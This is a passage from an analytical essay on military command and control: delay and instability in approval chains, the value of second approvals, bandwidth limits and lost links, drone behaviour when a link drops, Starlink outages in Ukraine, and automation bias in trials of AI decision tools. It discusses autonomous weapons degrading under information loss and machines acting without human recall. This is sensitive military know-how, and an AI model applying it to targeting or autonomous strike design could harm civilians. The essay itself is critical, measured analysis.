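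The outcome depends on the product ατ. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) gives the standard results. Up to ατ = 1/e (about 0.37), the surplus shrinks without overshooting. Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), the number swings back and forth, but the swings die away, while beyond π/2 the swings grow.

With α = 0.5 per minute, overshooting begins when reports are about 44 seconds old, and growing instability begins when they are about 3.1 minutes old. The table shows how a surplus of 10 drones changes when it has lasted some time before the division starts to correct it.

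| Age of reports | ατ | What happens to a surplus of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.25 | Shrinks steadily to zero |
| 1 minute | 0.5 | Becomes a shortage of 0.4, then fades |
| 2 minutes | 1.0 | Becomes a shortage of 5, then a surplus of 2.4, and fades |
| 4 minutes | 2.0 | Becomes a shortage of 15, then a surplus of 21, and keeps growing |

*On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions* (Wang, 2014) describes 1/e as critical damping, the point where the system returns to balance fastest, so a designer would aim for it. Wallace misleadingly calls it the critical point at which "thrashing" and instability begin, but the true stability limit is more than four times 1/e. In the table, reports one minute old already put the system past 1/e, yet it overshoots by less than half a drone.

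Both thresholds come from trying a solution of the form e^(st), where s is the rate of growth or decay. Putting it into the equation for the surplus gives s = −α · e^(−sτ). With x = sτ, this becomes x · e^x = −ατ. The left side never falls below −1/e for real x, so once ατ exceeds 1/e, no real s satisfies the equation and the solution must oscillate. The swings grow once ατ exceeds π/2. At exactly π/2 they stay the same size, and each full swing takes four times the delay, or about 12.6 minutes in this example.

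Small overshoots can still matter when a division cannot reverse an action. It can send a drone back, for example, but it cannot undo a rocket strike. The equation suits quantities that a staff adjusts repeatedly, such as patrols, supplies or the position of reserves. For a single strike, the decision margin is the better guide.

Real delays also vary, which changes the limits. If the ages of the reports follow an exponential distribution, overshooting begins at a mean age of 1/(4α), which is 30 seconds here, but the swings never grow, however high the mean age. Now suppose that reports pass through several layers, each adding an exponentially distributed delay with a mean of one minute, and that the division responds to the resulting mix of newer and older information. With α = 0.5, the swings die away with four layers but grow with five. Extra layers can therefore destabilise a headquarters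 through delay alone, without the thermodynamics in Wallace's model.

A headquarters can respond by correcting less strongly. Halving α to 0.25 doubles the delay it can tolerate, from 3.1 minutes to 6.3, but also slows its response to a real change.

### How far to trust the model

The claim that two stages are far worse than one is much less secure than these delay results, because Wallace sets the constants in F by hand, without measurements from a real headquarters. Changing the constants merges the two spikes into one. Wallace presents this as a best case, and the merged spike is still lower than the one-stage curve.

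Wallace also gets much the same narrow spikes from a formula for how infections multiply and another for how cracks spread, neither of which represents layers of authority. So finding such spikes in a real organisation would not show that approvals had caused them.

Wallace concludes that an Erlang distribution of order above one in an institution's decision times is a bad sign, but his mathematics does not directly support this. His formula for the cognition rate applies the distribution to information capacity, whereas in the approval example it describes how long people wait. The four 15-second approvals in that example have a distribution of order four, and they do better than a single one-minute approval.

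Complex solutions are also hard to interpret. If the equation has no real solution, the headquarters may be panicking, or the equation may no longer describe it. Nothing in the model supports the first explanation over the second.

Wallace acknowledges that the paper offers no empirical validation and describes its borrowings from physics as simplistic, entry-level approximations. One reviewer proposed a test that would use operational logs to estimate the delay and distortion in an organisation from how long its decisions take, how many levels are involved and how often messages are sent. Wallace lacked the resources to carry it out.

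An appendix compiled by the chatbot Perplexity applies the model to Russian and Ukrainian command practice. The source numbers cited for its claims about how the two armies behaved do not appear in its list of three sources, two of which concern cancer statistics. The appendix contains no measured decision times, so it cannot count as a test of the model, even if its account of the war is accurate.

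### What a second approval buys

Extra approvals can prevent mistakes. A brigade may know that the supposed launcher is a friendly vehicle. A division can see that the rockets would cross a helicopter route, or that another battery is already firing at the same target. The law of armed conflict requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and a division, unlike a drone crew, usually has lawyers to consult.

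*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) works out when a second approval improves decisions about investment projects, and the reasoning also applies to military orders. Let p₁ be each reviewer's chance of approving a good proposal and p₂ the chance of approving a bad one. If two independent reviewers must both approve, the chances become p₁² and p₂², so the second review blocks more good proposals as well as more bad ones.

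Take 100 proposed strikes, of which 80 are sound and 20 are mistaken, with p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.2. One reviewer approves 72 sound strikes and 4 mistaken ones. Two reviewers approve about 65 sound strikes and 0.8 mistaken ones. The second approval prevents 3.2 mistaken strikes and loses 7.2 sound ones, so it is worth having if a mistaken strike does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a sound one does good. In general, it is worth having when

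a · x₁ · p₁(1 − p₁) < (1 − a) · x₂ · p₂(1 − p₂)

where a is the share of proposals that are sound, x₁ is the gain from a sound one and x₂ is the harm from a mistaken one.

Sah and Stiglitz note that their basic model leaves out time. Time can be added by assuming that each approval again takes an average of one minute and that orders lapse after two minutes. One reviewer then approves about 62 sound strikes and 3.5 mistaken ones in time, while two reviewers approve about 38 and 0.5. The second approval now loses about 24 sound strikes to prevent 3 mistaken ones, so it is worthwhile only if a mistaken strike is at least about eight times as harmful as a sound one is useful. If orders remain valid for ten minutes, that ratio falls back to almost exactly 2.25. Many people would accept losing even eight sound strikes to prevent one mistaken strike that could hit a hospital.

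Adding reviewers can recover some of the lost time if they work in parallel. Sah and Stiglitz show that an organisation can combine chains, so that each chain requires every member's approval but any one chain can authorise the action. With two chains of two people and the same two-minute limit, a sound strike has a 73% chance of being approved in time and a mistaken one has a 5% chance. With a single reviewer, the chances are 78% and 17%. The two chains therefore lose few of the sound strikes a single reviewer would approve and stop most of the mistaken ones, but this takes four people instead of one and depends on them judging independently. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) examines the best number of reviewers when each review has a cost.

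According to the 1985 paper, the case for a hierarchy may be stronger when one unit's action affects another's, as when two batteries fire through the same airspace. But the paper also argues that superiors who keep the right to intervene take on a duty to do so when necessary, so they must keep gathering information. Delegating while keeping that right may therefore save less staff time than expected.

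### Evidence from laboratories and hospitals

The best measurements of second checks come from outside the armed forces. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024), Cymek asked people to search simulated breast X-rays for a hidden letter E, which appeared in only 10% of the images. People working alone found about 40% of the letters. Pairs who checked the same images separately found about 71% between them, but took roughly twice as much inspection time in total. Pairs also averaged 3.0 false alarms over 320 images, compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

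A letter counted as found if either person marked it. The closest military equivalent is a strike that either of two officers can stop if they spot a reason not to fire, such as a civilian car, in a drone picture. By that comparison, the experiment supports having a second person check, and its false alarms correspond to strikes that an officer stops needlessly.

In a second experiment, the second checkers saw marks they believed a partner had made. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while the first checkers spent 8.9. The second checkers were not significantly quicker or less accurate than people working alone, so the first checkers' extra care may explain part of the gap. Second checkers' effort dropped much more in an earlier experiment, where people had other tasks to do at the same time. A busy command staff is closer to that situation.

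Evidence from real work in hospitals is less encouraging. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic study in which researchers found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications when two nurses checked and 2.98 when one did. At that rate, about 1,160 double checks prevent one error. If each took a minute, preventing one error would take more than 19 hours, and the researchers doubted that so small an effect mattered clinically.

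Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses do or skip double-checks of medication. They report that earlier reviews found too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces medication errors. In observational studies, nurses did the required check in between half and nearly all cases. They skipped it because of time pressure, interruptions or the lack of a free colleague, and a rushed second check could become a formality. A rule that requires two approvals may therefore provide little real checking on busy days, while still causing the full delay on quiet ones.

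Zhao and colleagues recommend reserving independent double checks for higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to carry them out. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, an article from the U.S. National Defense University, similarly proposes mandatory human checkpoints for military AI at set levels of escalation, with deeper human involvement when the risk is high and more machine autonomy when time is short. INSS's *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare*, also from the university, warns that assessments can go out of date while people work through the cycle, and proposes that humans supervise the cycle rather than work inside it. Neither article's proposal is backed by trials. *Losing the Loop* also gives conflicting guidance for a strike that is both risky and urgent, such as one on a launcher that has stopped beside a village and will leave in two minutes.

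## How scarce bandwidth and lost links break the common picture

Modern staffs work from a common picture, a shared map of tracks that should look the same at every echelon. The maps match only while the links carry changes about as fast as they happen on the ground. A jammed or overcrowded link can lose some reports entirely, unlike a slow approval chain, which still produces an answer eventually, and the headquarters may not know what it has missed.

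### The slowest link that could work

Control theorists have worked out how little information can be enough to keep up. Their data-rate theorem applies to a linear system, which changes in each time step by the rule

x(k+1) = A · x(k) + B · u(k) + w(k)

Here x holds the quantities that somebody wants to control, u the corrections and w the disturbances from outside, while A and B are fixed matrices. Such a system has modes, combinations of the quantities that grow or shrink by a constant factor λ in each step when nobody intervenes. A mode with |λ| above 1 is unstable, because errors in it keep growing. To hold the system steady, information must reach the controller at a rate of R bits per step, where

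R > Σ log₂|λ|

and the sum covers the unstable modes. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) credits this general version to Tatikonda and Mitter, who built on earlier proofs for a single quantity.

Suppose a headquarters knows that a vehicle is somewhere in a 1 km stretch of road, and that without new information this stretch doubles in length every minute. After a minute it is 2 km long. One bit, the answer to a question such as "is it in the northern half?", cuts it back to 1 km. With less than one bit a minute, the stretch keeps growing. This is true whether the headquarters steers the vehicle or only follows it, because steering moves the stretch without shortening it.

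A picture of 200 independent tracks, each with two coordinates whose uncertainty doubles every minute, has 400 unstable modes with λ = 2. Each mode requires log₂ 2 = 1 bit a minute, so the minimum rate is 400 bits a minute, a little over a third of a full-length text message. If the tempo doubles, uncertainty doubles every 30 seconds and λ per minute becomes 4. Since log₂ 4 = 2, the minimum rate rises to 800 bits a minute.

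A link running exactly at the floor is too slow. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proves that a system whose errors grow by a factor a in each step needs a choice of ⌊a⌋ + 1 different messages per step, where ⌊a⌋ is a rounded down to a whole number. When a is 1.5, two possible messages, or one bit, are enough. When a is exactly 2, the controller needs three, because one bit only cancels the doubling and the uncertainty added by each new disturbance remains.

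### Why real links need far more

The theorem guarantees only that the error stays within some limit, which may be uselessly wide. In the simplest case Kostina and colleagues discuss, each disturbance is at most B and the controller receives one bit per step. The error then settles within B/(1 − a/2). For disturbances of up to 10 metres, this limit is 40 metres when a = 1.5, 200 metres when a = 1.9 and 2 km when a = 1.99.

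The doubling in the example is also artificial. A lorry that can do 60 km/h adds at most 1 km a minute to the uncertainty about its position, so the uncertainty grows steadily rather than doubling. Its λ is 1, and log₂ 1 is 0, so the theorem sets no positive minimum rate. The rate depends instead on how accurately somebody needs to know the position. If a report fixes the lorry to within 100 metres in each coordinate, the margin grows to 200 metres in six seconds, and one bit halves it again. Keeping 200 such lorries within 200 metres therefore takes ten bits a minute for each of a lorry's two coordinates, or 4,000 bits a minute in total.

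Engineers usually rate a noisy link by its Shannon capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry data with an arbitrarily low chance of error if each message can be spread over a long block. A controller can't wait for a long block to finish, and in an unstable system an uncorrected error keeps growing. Sahai and Mitter's *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* showed that Shannon capacity is therefore the wrong measure. The link must meet a stricter standard, under which the chance of still being wrong about an old message falls fast enough over time.

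Units also share links and have to take turns. If a link carries one report per second, each of 200 tracks gets a report every 200 seconds, and under the doubling assumption its uncertainty grows tenfold between reports. If one report is lost, the gap doubles and the uncertainty grows a hundredfold. In *Stabilizing scheduling logic for networked control systems*, Dasgupta (2025) designed repeating schedules that keep every system on such a network stable despite losses, as long as the network has enough capacity for the number of systems on it.

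Most of the traffic isn't position data. Each report also needs a time, an identity and an address, and standard internet addressing alone adds at least 28 bytes to a message. With 200 tracks each reported once a minute, addressing takes at least 44,800 bits a minute, over a hundred times the floor. AI tools can add far more. In the simulated drone battles of *A cognitive synergetic hierarchical framework for UAV swarm combat*, language models' written reasoning took up 45.2 kilobytes per second in large swarms, or about 22 million bits a minute, before compression cut this by over 73%.

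### Wallace's prediction of sudden collapse

Before his work on layers of approval, Rodrick Wallace tried to extend the data-rate theorem from linear systems to thinking ones. Wallace (2016), in *Canonical failure modes of real-time control systems*, predicted that "automatons and man/machine cockpits" under stress would fail suddenly rather than gradually. The failures range from ordinary loss of control to a state in which "all targets are enemies". *Canonical instabilities of autonomous weapons under fog-of-war constraints* makes the same prediction for fully autonomous weapons short of incoming information. Wallace (2016), in *Canonical instabilities of autonomous vehicle systems*, added that a command system could meet the theorem's minimum data rate and still collapse into behaviour at odds with its mission. Wallace (2022), in *How AI founders on adversarial landscapes of fog and friction*,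 extended the claim to all AI, concluding that no change to any present or future system could make it immune when a sophisticated opponent attacks it in the confusion of war.

*On the Inherent Instability of Biocognition* (Wallace, Leonova and Gochhait, 2022) sets out the argument, which rests on the same analogy with heat as the model of approvals. Each pattern of behaviour needs control information at some rate H, and the system follows that pattern with a probability proportional to e^(−H/g), where the "temperature" g now depends on the channel's capacity. A physical system that cools settles into its ground state, the state of lowest energy. By analogy, a system that gets too little information settles into whatever behaviour needs the least of it.

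An invented example shows how fast that can happen. Suppose a weapon has 1,000 patterns of behaviour that tell friend from foe, each with H = 5, and one crude pattern with H = 1 that treats every contact alike. At g = 1, the weapon tells friend from foe 95% of the time. That falls to 83% at g = 0.75, 25% at g = 0.5 and 4% at g = 0.4.

But this formula doesn't imply that the crude pattern must be hostile. Treating every contact as friendly takes just as little information, so a weapon short of information might equally well never fire. And the theorem that Wallace started from allows a much more gradual decline. If the link for the 200 tracks carries 360 bits a minute instead of 400, each coordinate gets 0.9 bits and its uncertainty grows by about 7% a minute, doubling in ten minutes. The staff could also drop a little over 20 tracks and keep the uncertainty of the rest under control.

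The theorem is mathematically proved. Kostina and colleagues extended their exact result to fixed delays and to links that lose a small share of messages. Nonlinear systems are harder, and *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) notes that holding one at a single point and keeping it within a region are fundamentally different problems, whereas similar methods solve both for linear systems. Wallace's extension of the theorem to cockpits, staffs and AI is a conjecture, and Wallace, Leonova and Gochhait call one of its central approximations "a very crude model". Wallace's latest version, *Beyond Index Hacking* (2026), says that AI safety has plenty of theory and measurement but almost nothing to connect them, and it still presents its own equations as material that could become statistical tools.

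### How units end up with different pictures

When reports on a vehicle stop, its symbol may stay on the map unchanged. If the vehicle can do 60 km/h across country, it could be anywhere in an area of about 3 km² after one minute and 79 km² after five. Some software moves the symbol along the last known course, which helps while the vehicle stays on the motorway but makes an old track look current once the vehicle turns off. Wallace, Leonova and Gochhait compare an unobserved target to a drifting particle, so the error in its estimated position grows with the square root of time. That might suit a patrol wandering in a wood, but the error grows much faster for a lorry driving steadily away.

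Old reports also produce duplicates. Suppose two units see the same lorry 30 seconds apart and one report carries the wrong time. At 60 km/h, the two positions are 500 metres apart. Software that merges tracks within 200 metres will show two lorries, and the division may fire rockets at both. Widening the limit to 600 metres removes the duplicate but also merges two real lorries driving 400 metres apart.

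*Meaningful human command* (2023) describes a military simulation in which analysts can delay, corrupt or drop messages. Subordinates who receive late or inaccurate data then act on whatever version of the common picture they have, and the orders they carry out may not match what the commander intended.

Acknowledgements are of limited help because they can be lost too. Suppose a division sends fire orders to a battery over a link that loses 10% of messages at random, and the battery confirms each order it receives. The division will get no confirmation for 19% of its orders, even though the battery received nearly half of those. If the division sends an unconfirmed order again, the battery may fire twice. If it assumes the order was lost and sends a helicopter through the area, the battery's fire could hit the helicopter.

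A lost message blocks acceptable actions under command by permission, but lets forbidden ones through under command by negation, because the subordinate takes silence as consent. A compromise is to treat silence as consent only after the superior's equipment has automatically confirmed that the report arrived. The table again assumes that each message has a 10% chance of getting lost and that superiors answer in time.

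| Rule | Acceptable action goes ahead | Forbidden action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Command by permission | 81% | 0% |
| Command by negation | 100% | 19% |
| Command by negation, after an automatic receipt | 81% | 8% |

On these figures the compromise looks worse than asking permission, but its automatic receipt comes back at once, whereas an approval waits for a busy officer. In a complete blackout, plain command by negation lets every forbidden action through, while the compromise and asking permission let through none.

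All of this is harder when nobody knows that the link has failed. A screen with no new reports may mean a quiet sector or a dead link. Units can send a short signal at fixed intervals so that its absence is noticeable, but detecting failures faster also means more false alarms. With a signal every 10 seconds and 10% random losses, a rule that declares the link dead after three misses in a row takes about half a minute to detect a real failure and gives about eight false alarms a day. Cutting that to two misses saves ten seconds but gives nearly 80 false alarms a day. The scheme in Kostina and colleagues' proof has a similar safeguard. On a fixed schedule, it uses one message to check whether the system has escaped its expected range. If it has, the controller stops correcting and searches a wider and wider range until it finds the system.

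Even users who notice a failure may not know its cause. Rondeaux points out in *The Algorithmic Fog of War* (January 2026) that Ukrainian commanders whose software misbehaves have to guess whether they face a glitch, jamming or corrupted data. A unit might wait out a glitch, but it should move or change frequency if somebody is jamming it. Partial faults can also be dangerous. The cruiser USS Gettysburg had trouble with both its Link 16 data link and its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment when it shot down an American fighter in 2024.

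### What a drone does when its link drops

An uncrewed machine that loses contact has to follow a rule that people gave it beforehand. The rule may be to stop, return, continue or decide for itself.

Stopping when the link is lost suits a ground robot in a warehouse. On a battlefield, the stopped robot may block the only road or fall into enemy hands. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight, and a quadcopter can hover only until its battery runs down. An opponent who learns that the machines stop when they lose their link can halt a whole fleet with one jammer.

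Flying home after losing the control link saves a drone if it can find the way. The jamming that cut the link may also block satellite navigation. The flight home can lead an observer to the crew, and the drone may approach friendly air defenders who have lost its track and do not expect it.

Over short gaps, continuing may mean repeating the last command, a rule that *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints* (2025) builds into its model of a remotely controlled system. This works well in straight flight, but a drone whose last command was to turn by three degrees a second will have turned 60 degrees after 20 seconds. Over longer gaps, continuing means carrying on with the mission, and the commander can no longer recall the machine. Suppose a strike drone flies for 30 minutes, and each minute there is a 2% chance of something that makes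 the strike wrong, such as a ceasefire or a family sheltering beside the target. If the link works until five minutes before impact, the chance of an unwanted strike that nobody can stop is about 10%. If the link fails at launch, the chance is about 45%.

Letting the machine decide removes the need for a link, but then nobody can correct its decisions. Operators of sea drones use the satellite link to view video and classify targets, as the defence researcher Sidharth Kaushal explained in Reuters' *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025). If the link is lost, the boat must classify targets itself or leave them unclassified.

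*Meaningful human command* proposes that commanders record their decisions in advance, when they have time to think. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in a chapter also titled *Meaningful Human Command*, want to extend mission command to machines, so that people set the intent and limits instead of steering the machines. But when they assess whether machines can meet the principles of mission command, their answer for several principles is "Yes and No", depending on the context. Instructions written in advance cover only the situations that somebody foresaw, and a recall usually matters most in unforeseen ones.

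### Satellite outages in Ukraine

Ukraine's forces depend heavily on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. It connects units, carries drone video and, according to Militarnyi's *Global Starlink Outage*, supports commanders' situational awareness. Troops came to rely on it partly because it resists jamming, though not perfectly. Rondeaux writes that before Russia's May 2024 offensive in the Kharkiv region, the 92nd Assault Brigade reported that its service had become intermittent. The brigade could no longer share intelligence quickly and fell back on text messages.

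In the longest of the recent outages, Starlink went down along the entire front for about two and a half hours on the night of 24 July 2025, without any enemy involvement. *Starlink back online overnight* (Protz, 2025) quotes a Starlink vice president who blamed a failure of the internal software that runs the core network. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that crews had flown combat missions without video and used strike drones for reconnaissance, according to Reuters' *Ukraine says Starlinks global outage hit its military communications*. Another drone commander said his unit had postponed several missions, Polskie Radio reported. Service failed along the whole front again on 15 September. Brovdi announced the failure at 07:28, and the connection began to return at 08:02, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Starlink fails again at the frontline* (2025).

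These crews improvised and did less, which looks more like gradual decline than Wallace's collapse. But people were making the decisions, and the outages were short. Oleksandr Dmitriev, who founded a system that gathers video from thousands of drone crews, was more pessimistic and told Reuters that without the internet "the ability to conduct combat operations is practically gone". He wanted local networks that work without it. These would let neighbouring units communicate, but each cut-off group would build up its own version of the map.

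In early 2026 SpaceX introduced speed limits to stop Russian drone units from using its Starlink terminals. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) explains that Ukrainian terminals kept working because they could use Starshield, the military version. On 14 October Starshield connections began to fail above 160 km/h. The next day the threshold fell to 60–80 km/h, and a day later it rose again. Western media attributed the October limits to the Trump administration, which was in a dispute with Kyiv.

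A presidential adviser wrote that nobody had warned Ukrainian forces about the Starlink speed limits and that several missions failed. One corps noticed connections dropping for 10 to 20 seconds at only 110–120 km/h. "The drones kept moving", it said in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026), but they became harder to control. A drone at those speeds covers 300 to 670 metres during such a gap. A test of the terminal on the ground would not have revealed the problem. *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (Blann and Morton, 2026) reports that commanders lost drones before the limits ended. On 24 October Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced that connections were stable above 400 km/h.

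The limit came back in November, when President Zelensky complained on the 12th of a 161 km/h cap along the entire front and in occupied territory, according to Meduza's *Zelensky says Starshield again being restricted at the front* (2026). He said that interceptors could no longer reach Russian jet-powered drones in time and that some of the drones had hit their targets. An interceptor with 20 km to fly needs three minutes at 400 km/h and seven and a half at 161 km/h, so the decision margin shrinks by four and a half minutes even if everyone at headquarters works as fast as before.

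*Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026) gives a narrower account from military sources, who said on 27 November that the limits applied only over occupied land, where they were hampering Ukraine's medium-range strikes. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officers and officials, who know what happened to their missions but also want the service restored. They describe lost video, lost drones and cancelled flights, but not what commanders' maps showed during the outages. Stale and duplicate tracks are likely but undocumented.

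## How people and staffs use machine advice when time is short

If a vehicle has moved but its symbol remains in the old place on the map, the error does no harm until somebody acts on it. Whether they do depends on how much they trust the display and whether they have time to check it. People in a hurry may trust a machine too much, lose track of what it is doing, or ignore it when it is right. Psychologists have run many experiments on excessive trust, but few with soldiers. Most of the evidence about whole staffs comes from an air force's trials of tools it may later buy.

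### Trusting too much, losing track and trusting too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available information contradicts it. Suppose software searches drone video for rocket launchers and an operator checks what it finds. If the software marks a farm lorry as a launcher and the operator approves a strike even though the video shows hay bales on the back, the operator has made an error of commission. If the software misses a real launcher and the operator doesn't look for one because no alert has appeared, the operator has made an error of omission. Time pressure should encourage both errors, because accepting the advice is much faster than checking it against the video.

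Operators can lose situation awareness without holding a false belief about any particular vehicle, because they stop following events that the machine is handling. This does harm when they have to step in. Suppose a missile will arrive in 40 seconds, and choosing and carrying out a response takes 30. An operator who has followed the tracks needs 5 seconds to grasp the situation, which leaves a decision margin of 5 seconds. An operator who has to work out the situation from scratch needs 25 seconds and is 15 seconds late.

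The same problem limits how many drones one person can supervise. If each drone needs 20 seconds of attention and then flies safely alone for 100 seconds, one operator can supervise six, because six turns of 20 seconds fill the 120-second cycle. Software that lets each drone fly alone for 400 seconds would raise the limit to 21 if each still needed only 20 seconds of attention. But after nearly seven minutes away from a drone, the operator may need 40 seconds to work out what it has been doing, which would lower the limit to 11. If an attack then cuts the time each drone can safely fly alone to 50 seconds, the operator can manage only two of the 11 drones in the air.

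In algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, people reject a machine's advice even though its record gives them good reason to accept it. False alarms encourage this. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, and that the software flags 95% of the launchers and 5% of everything else. It will raise about 59 alarms, and nine or ten will be real. An operator who dismisses every alarm will be right about 84% of the time but will miss every launcher. Checking all the alarms at 30 seconds each takes half an hour. With only ten minutes, the operator can check 20 and will find about three launchers.

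Time pressure may increase reliance on a machine with a good reputation and reduce reliance on one with a bad reputation, because people who have no time to test an alarm must fall back on their existing opinion of the machine. This is only a plausible guess, but it would help explain why experiments on time pressure disagree.

### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, identified military aircraft. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

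People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. But changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right, so these figures measure reliance on the machine rather than automation bias. Participants also had good reason to want help, since they got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, and random guessing would have averaged 2.5.

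People changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds than in the easier ones. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure, because the researchers varied the time limit together with how much of the aircraft they hid, and always put the harder rounds last.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice. The cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, and the civilians in 9.0%.

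Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjustment for practice scores, background in AI and other differences. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The description made little difference to the young civilians.

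The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, and concludes that people are more likely to dismiss good advice than to accept bad advice. These figures are probably far too high. The cadets saw 1,180 easier pictures in total and received AI advice on about 44% of them, or 519. The paper's count covers 516 rounds, nearly the same number, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Since the paper defines following advice as switching to it, a cadet who kept an initially correct answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The experiment therefore provides useful evidence about automation bias but little about aversion. By the same reasoning, bad advice probably overturned right answers more often than the rates of 8.3% and 18.2% suggest, because some participants had already made the same mistake as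 the AI.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' advantage, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right against 52%, and took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. Fewer than half of those invited took part. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

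Neither experiment measured errors of omission or loss of situation awareness, because participants always judged the picture before they received any advice. In a real command post, the machine's label is often on the screen before anyone has judged the picture.

Researchers cite air defenders as examples of both too much and too little trust in machines. Horowitz and Kahn cite the Patriot missile accidents of 2003, in which crews tended to defer to automated settings. Kahn and colleagues argue that the crew of USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification by the ship's Aegis system in 1988.

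### What a time limit changes

A medical experiment isolates the effect of time pressure more cleanly. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (*Stuck on Suggestions*, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Half the images in each session had a time limit.

The AI made the experts more accurate overall and partly offset the harm time pressure did to their unaided work. It also led to automation bias, in which an expert abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI, at a rate of about 7%. The time limit did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger.

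A measure called the weight of advice shows how both can be true:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means somebody ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. Suppose an analyst correctly counts 40 vehicles in a satellite image and the software reports 80. The analyst's final answer is 52 with a weight of 0.3 and 64 with a weight of 0.6. The analyst gives in to the same bad advice in both cases, but the error doubles from 12 vehicles to 24. The pathologists gave the AI's advice more weight when they were short of time, but they still gave slightly more weight to their own first estimates.

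If an adviser is as accurate as the analyst and works independently, averaging their two estimates is usually the best policy, so giving weight to advice isn't in itself a bias. Earlier studies that Rosbach and colleagues review found that people move only about 30% of the way toward the advice, which suggests that in many settings they would do better to give it more weight.

Other research on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which people relied more on automation when they had less time and a 2022 study in which they relied on it less. The pathologists who had more professional experience or more confidence in their unaided judgement tended to rely less on the AI. All of them used the AI in the second session, so practice may explain some of their improvement, and a sample of 28 is too small to rule out that time pressure sometimes makes automation bias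 more common. Even if a commander made no more errors under time pressure, the outcome would be worse if each error were larger.

### The U.S. Air Force's staff trials

In April 2025 the U.S. Air Force began a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each one, software companies and an Air Force team spend about two weeks building AI tools for one part of a battle staff's job, and military staff then use the tools in a simulated battle. The table gives figures that officials and participants have published.

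| Trial | Task | People alone | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Choose weapons for a target | About 16 minutes; 3 options | About 8 seconds; 10 options, not all workable |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Plan a course of action | About 19 minutes; 48% viable | Under 1 minute; 97% viable for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identify objects, match weapons and plan | 50 to 60 minutes for one task | Five or six tasks in the same time |

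Major General Robert Claude's DASH-2 figures, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, imply that the software was 120 times faster. Breaking Defense (2025) reported about 400 times, while Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said sixteen times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The accounts also differ on the number of options produced. Ten options against three is roughly a threefold increase, but the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* gives a factor of 30. The officials may have been describing different tools or different measures. All the accounts describe the software as much faster, but they don't support any precise multiple.

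The quality of the recommendations is harder to judge. According to the Department of War, the DASH-2 software was about as accurate as people. One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and a single correction to its algorithm would have raised that above 90%. Claude said a typical mistake was to propose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. An officer who took part told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

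In DASH-3, teams planned more complicated operations, such as protecting a disabled ship or moving aircraft away from a damaged base. The official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), reports that 97% of machine plans were viable, compared with 48% of human plans, but it compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. The Air Force also scored the plans itself while running the programme that the results would help to justify.

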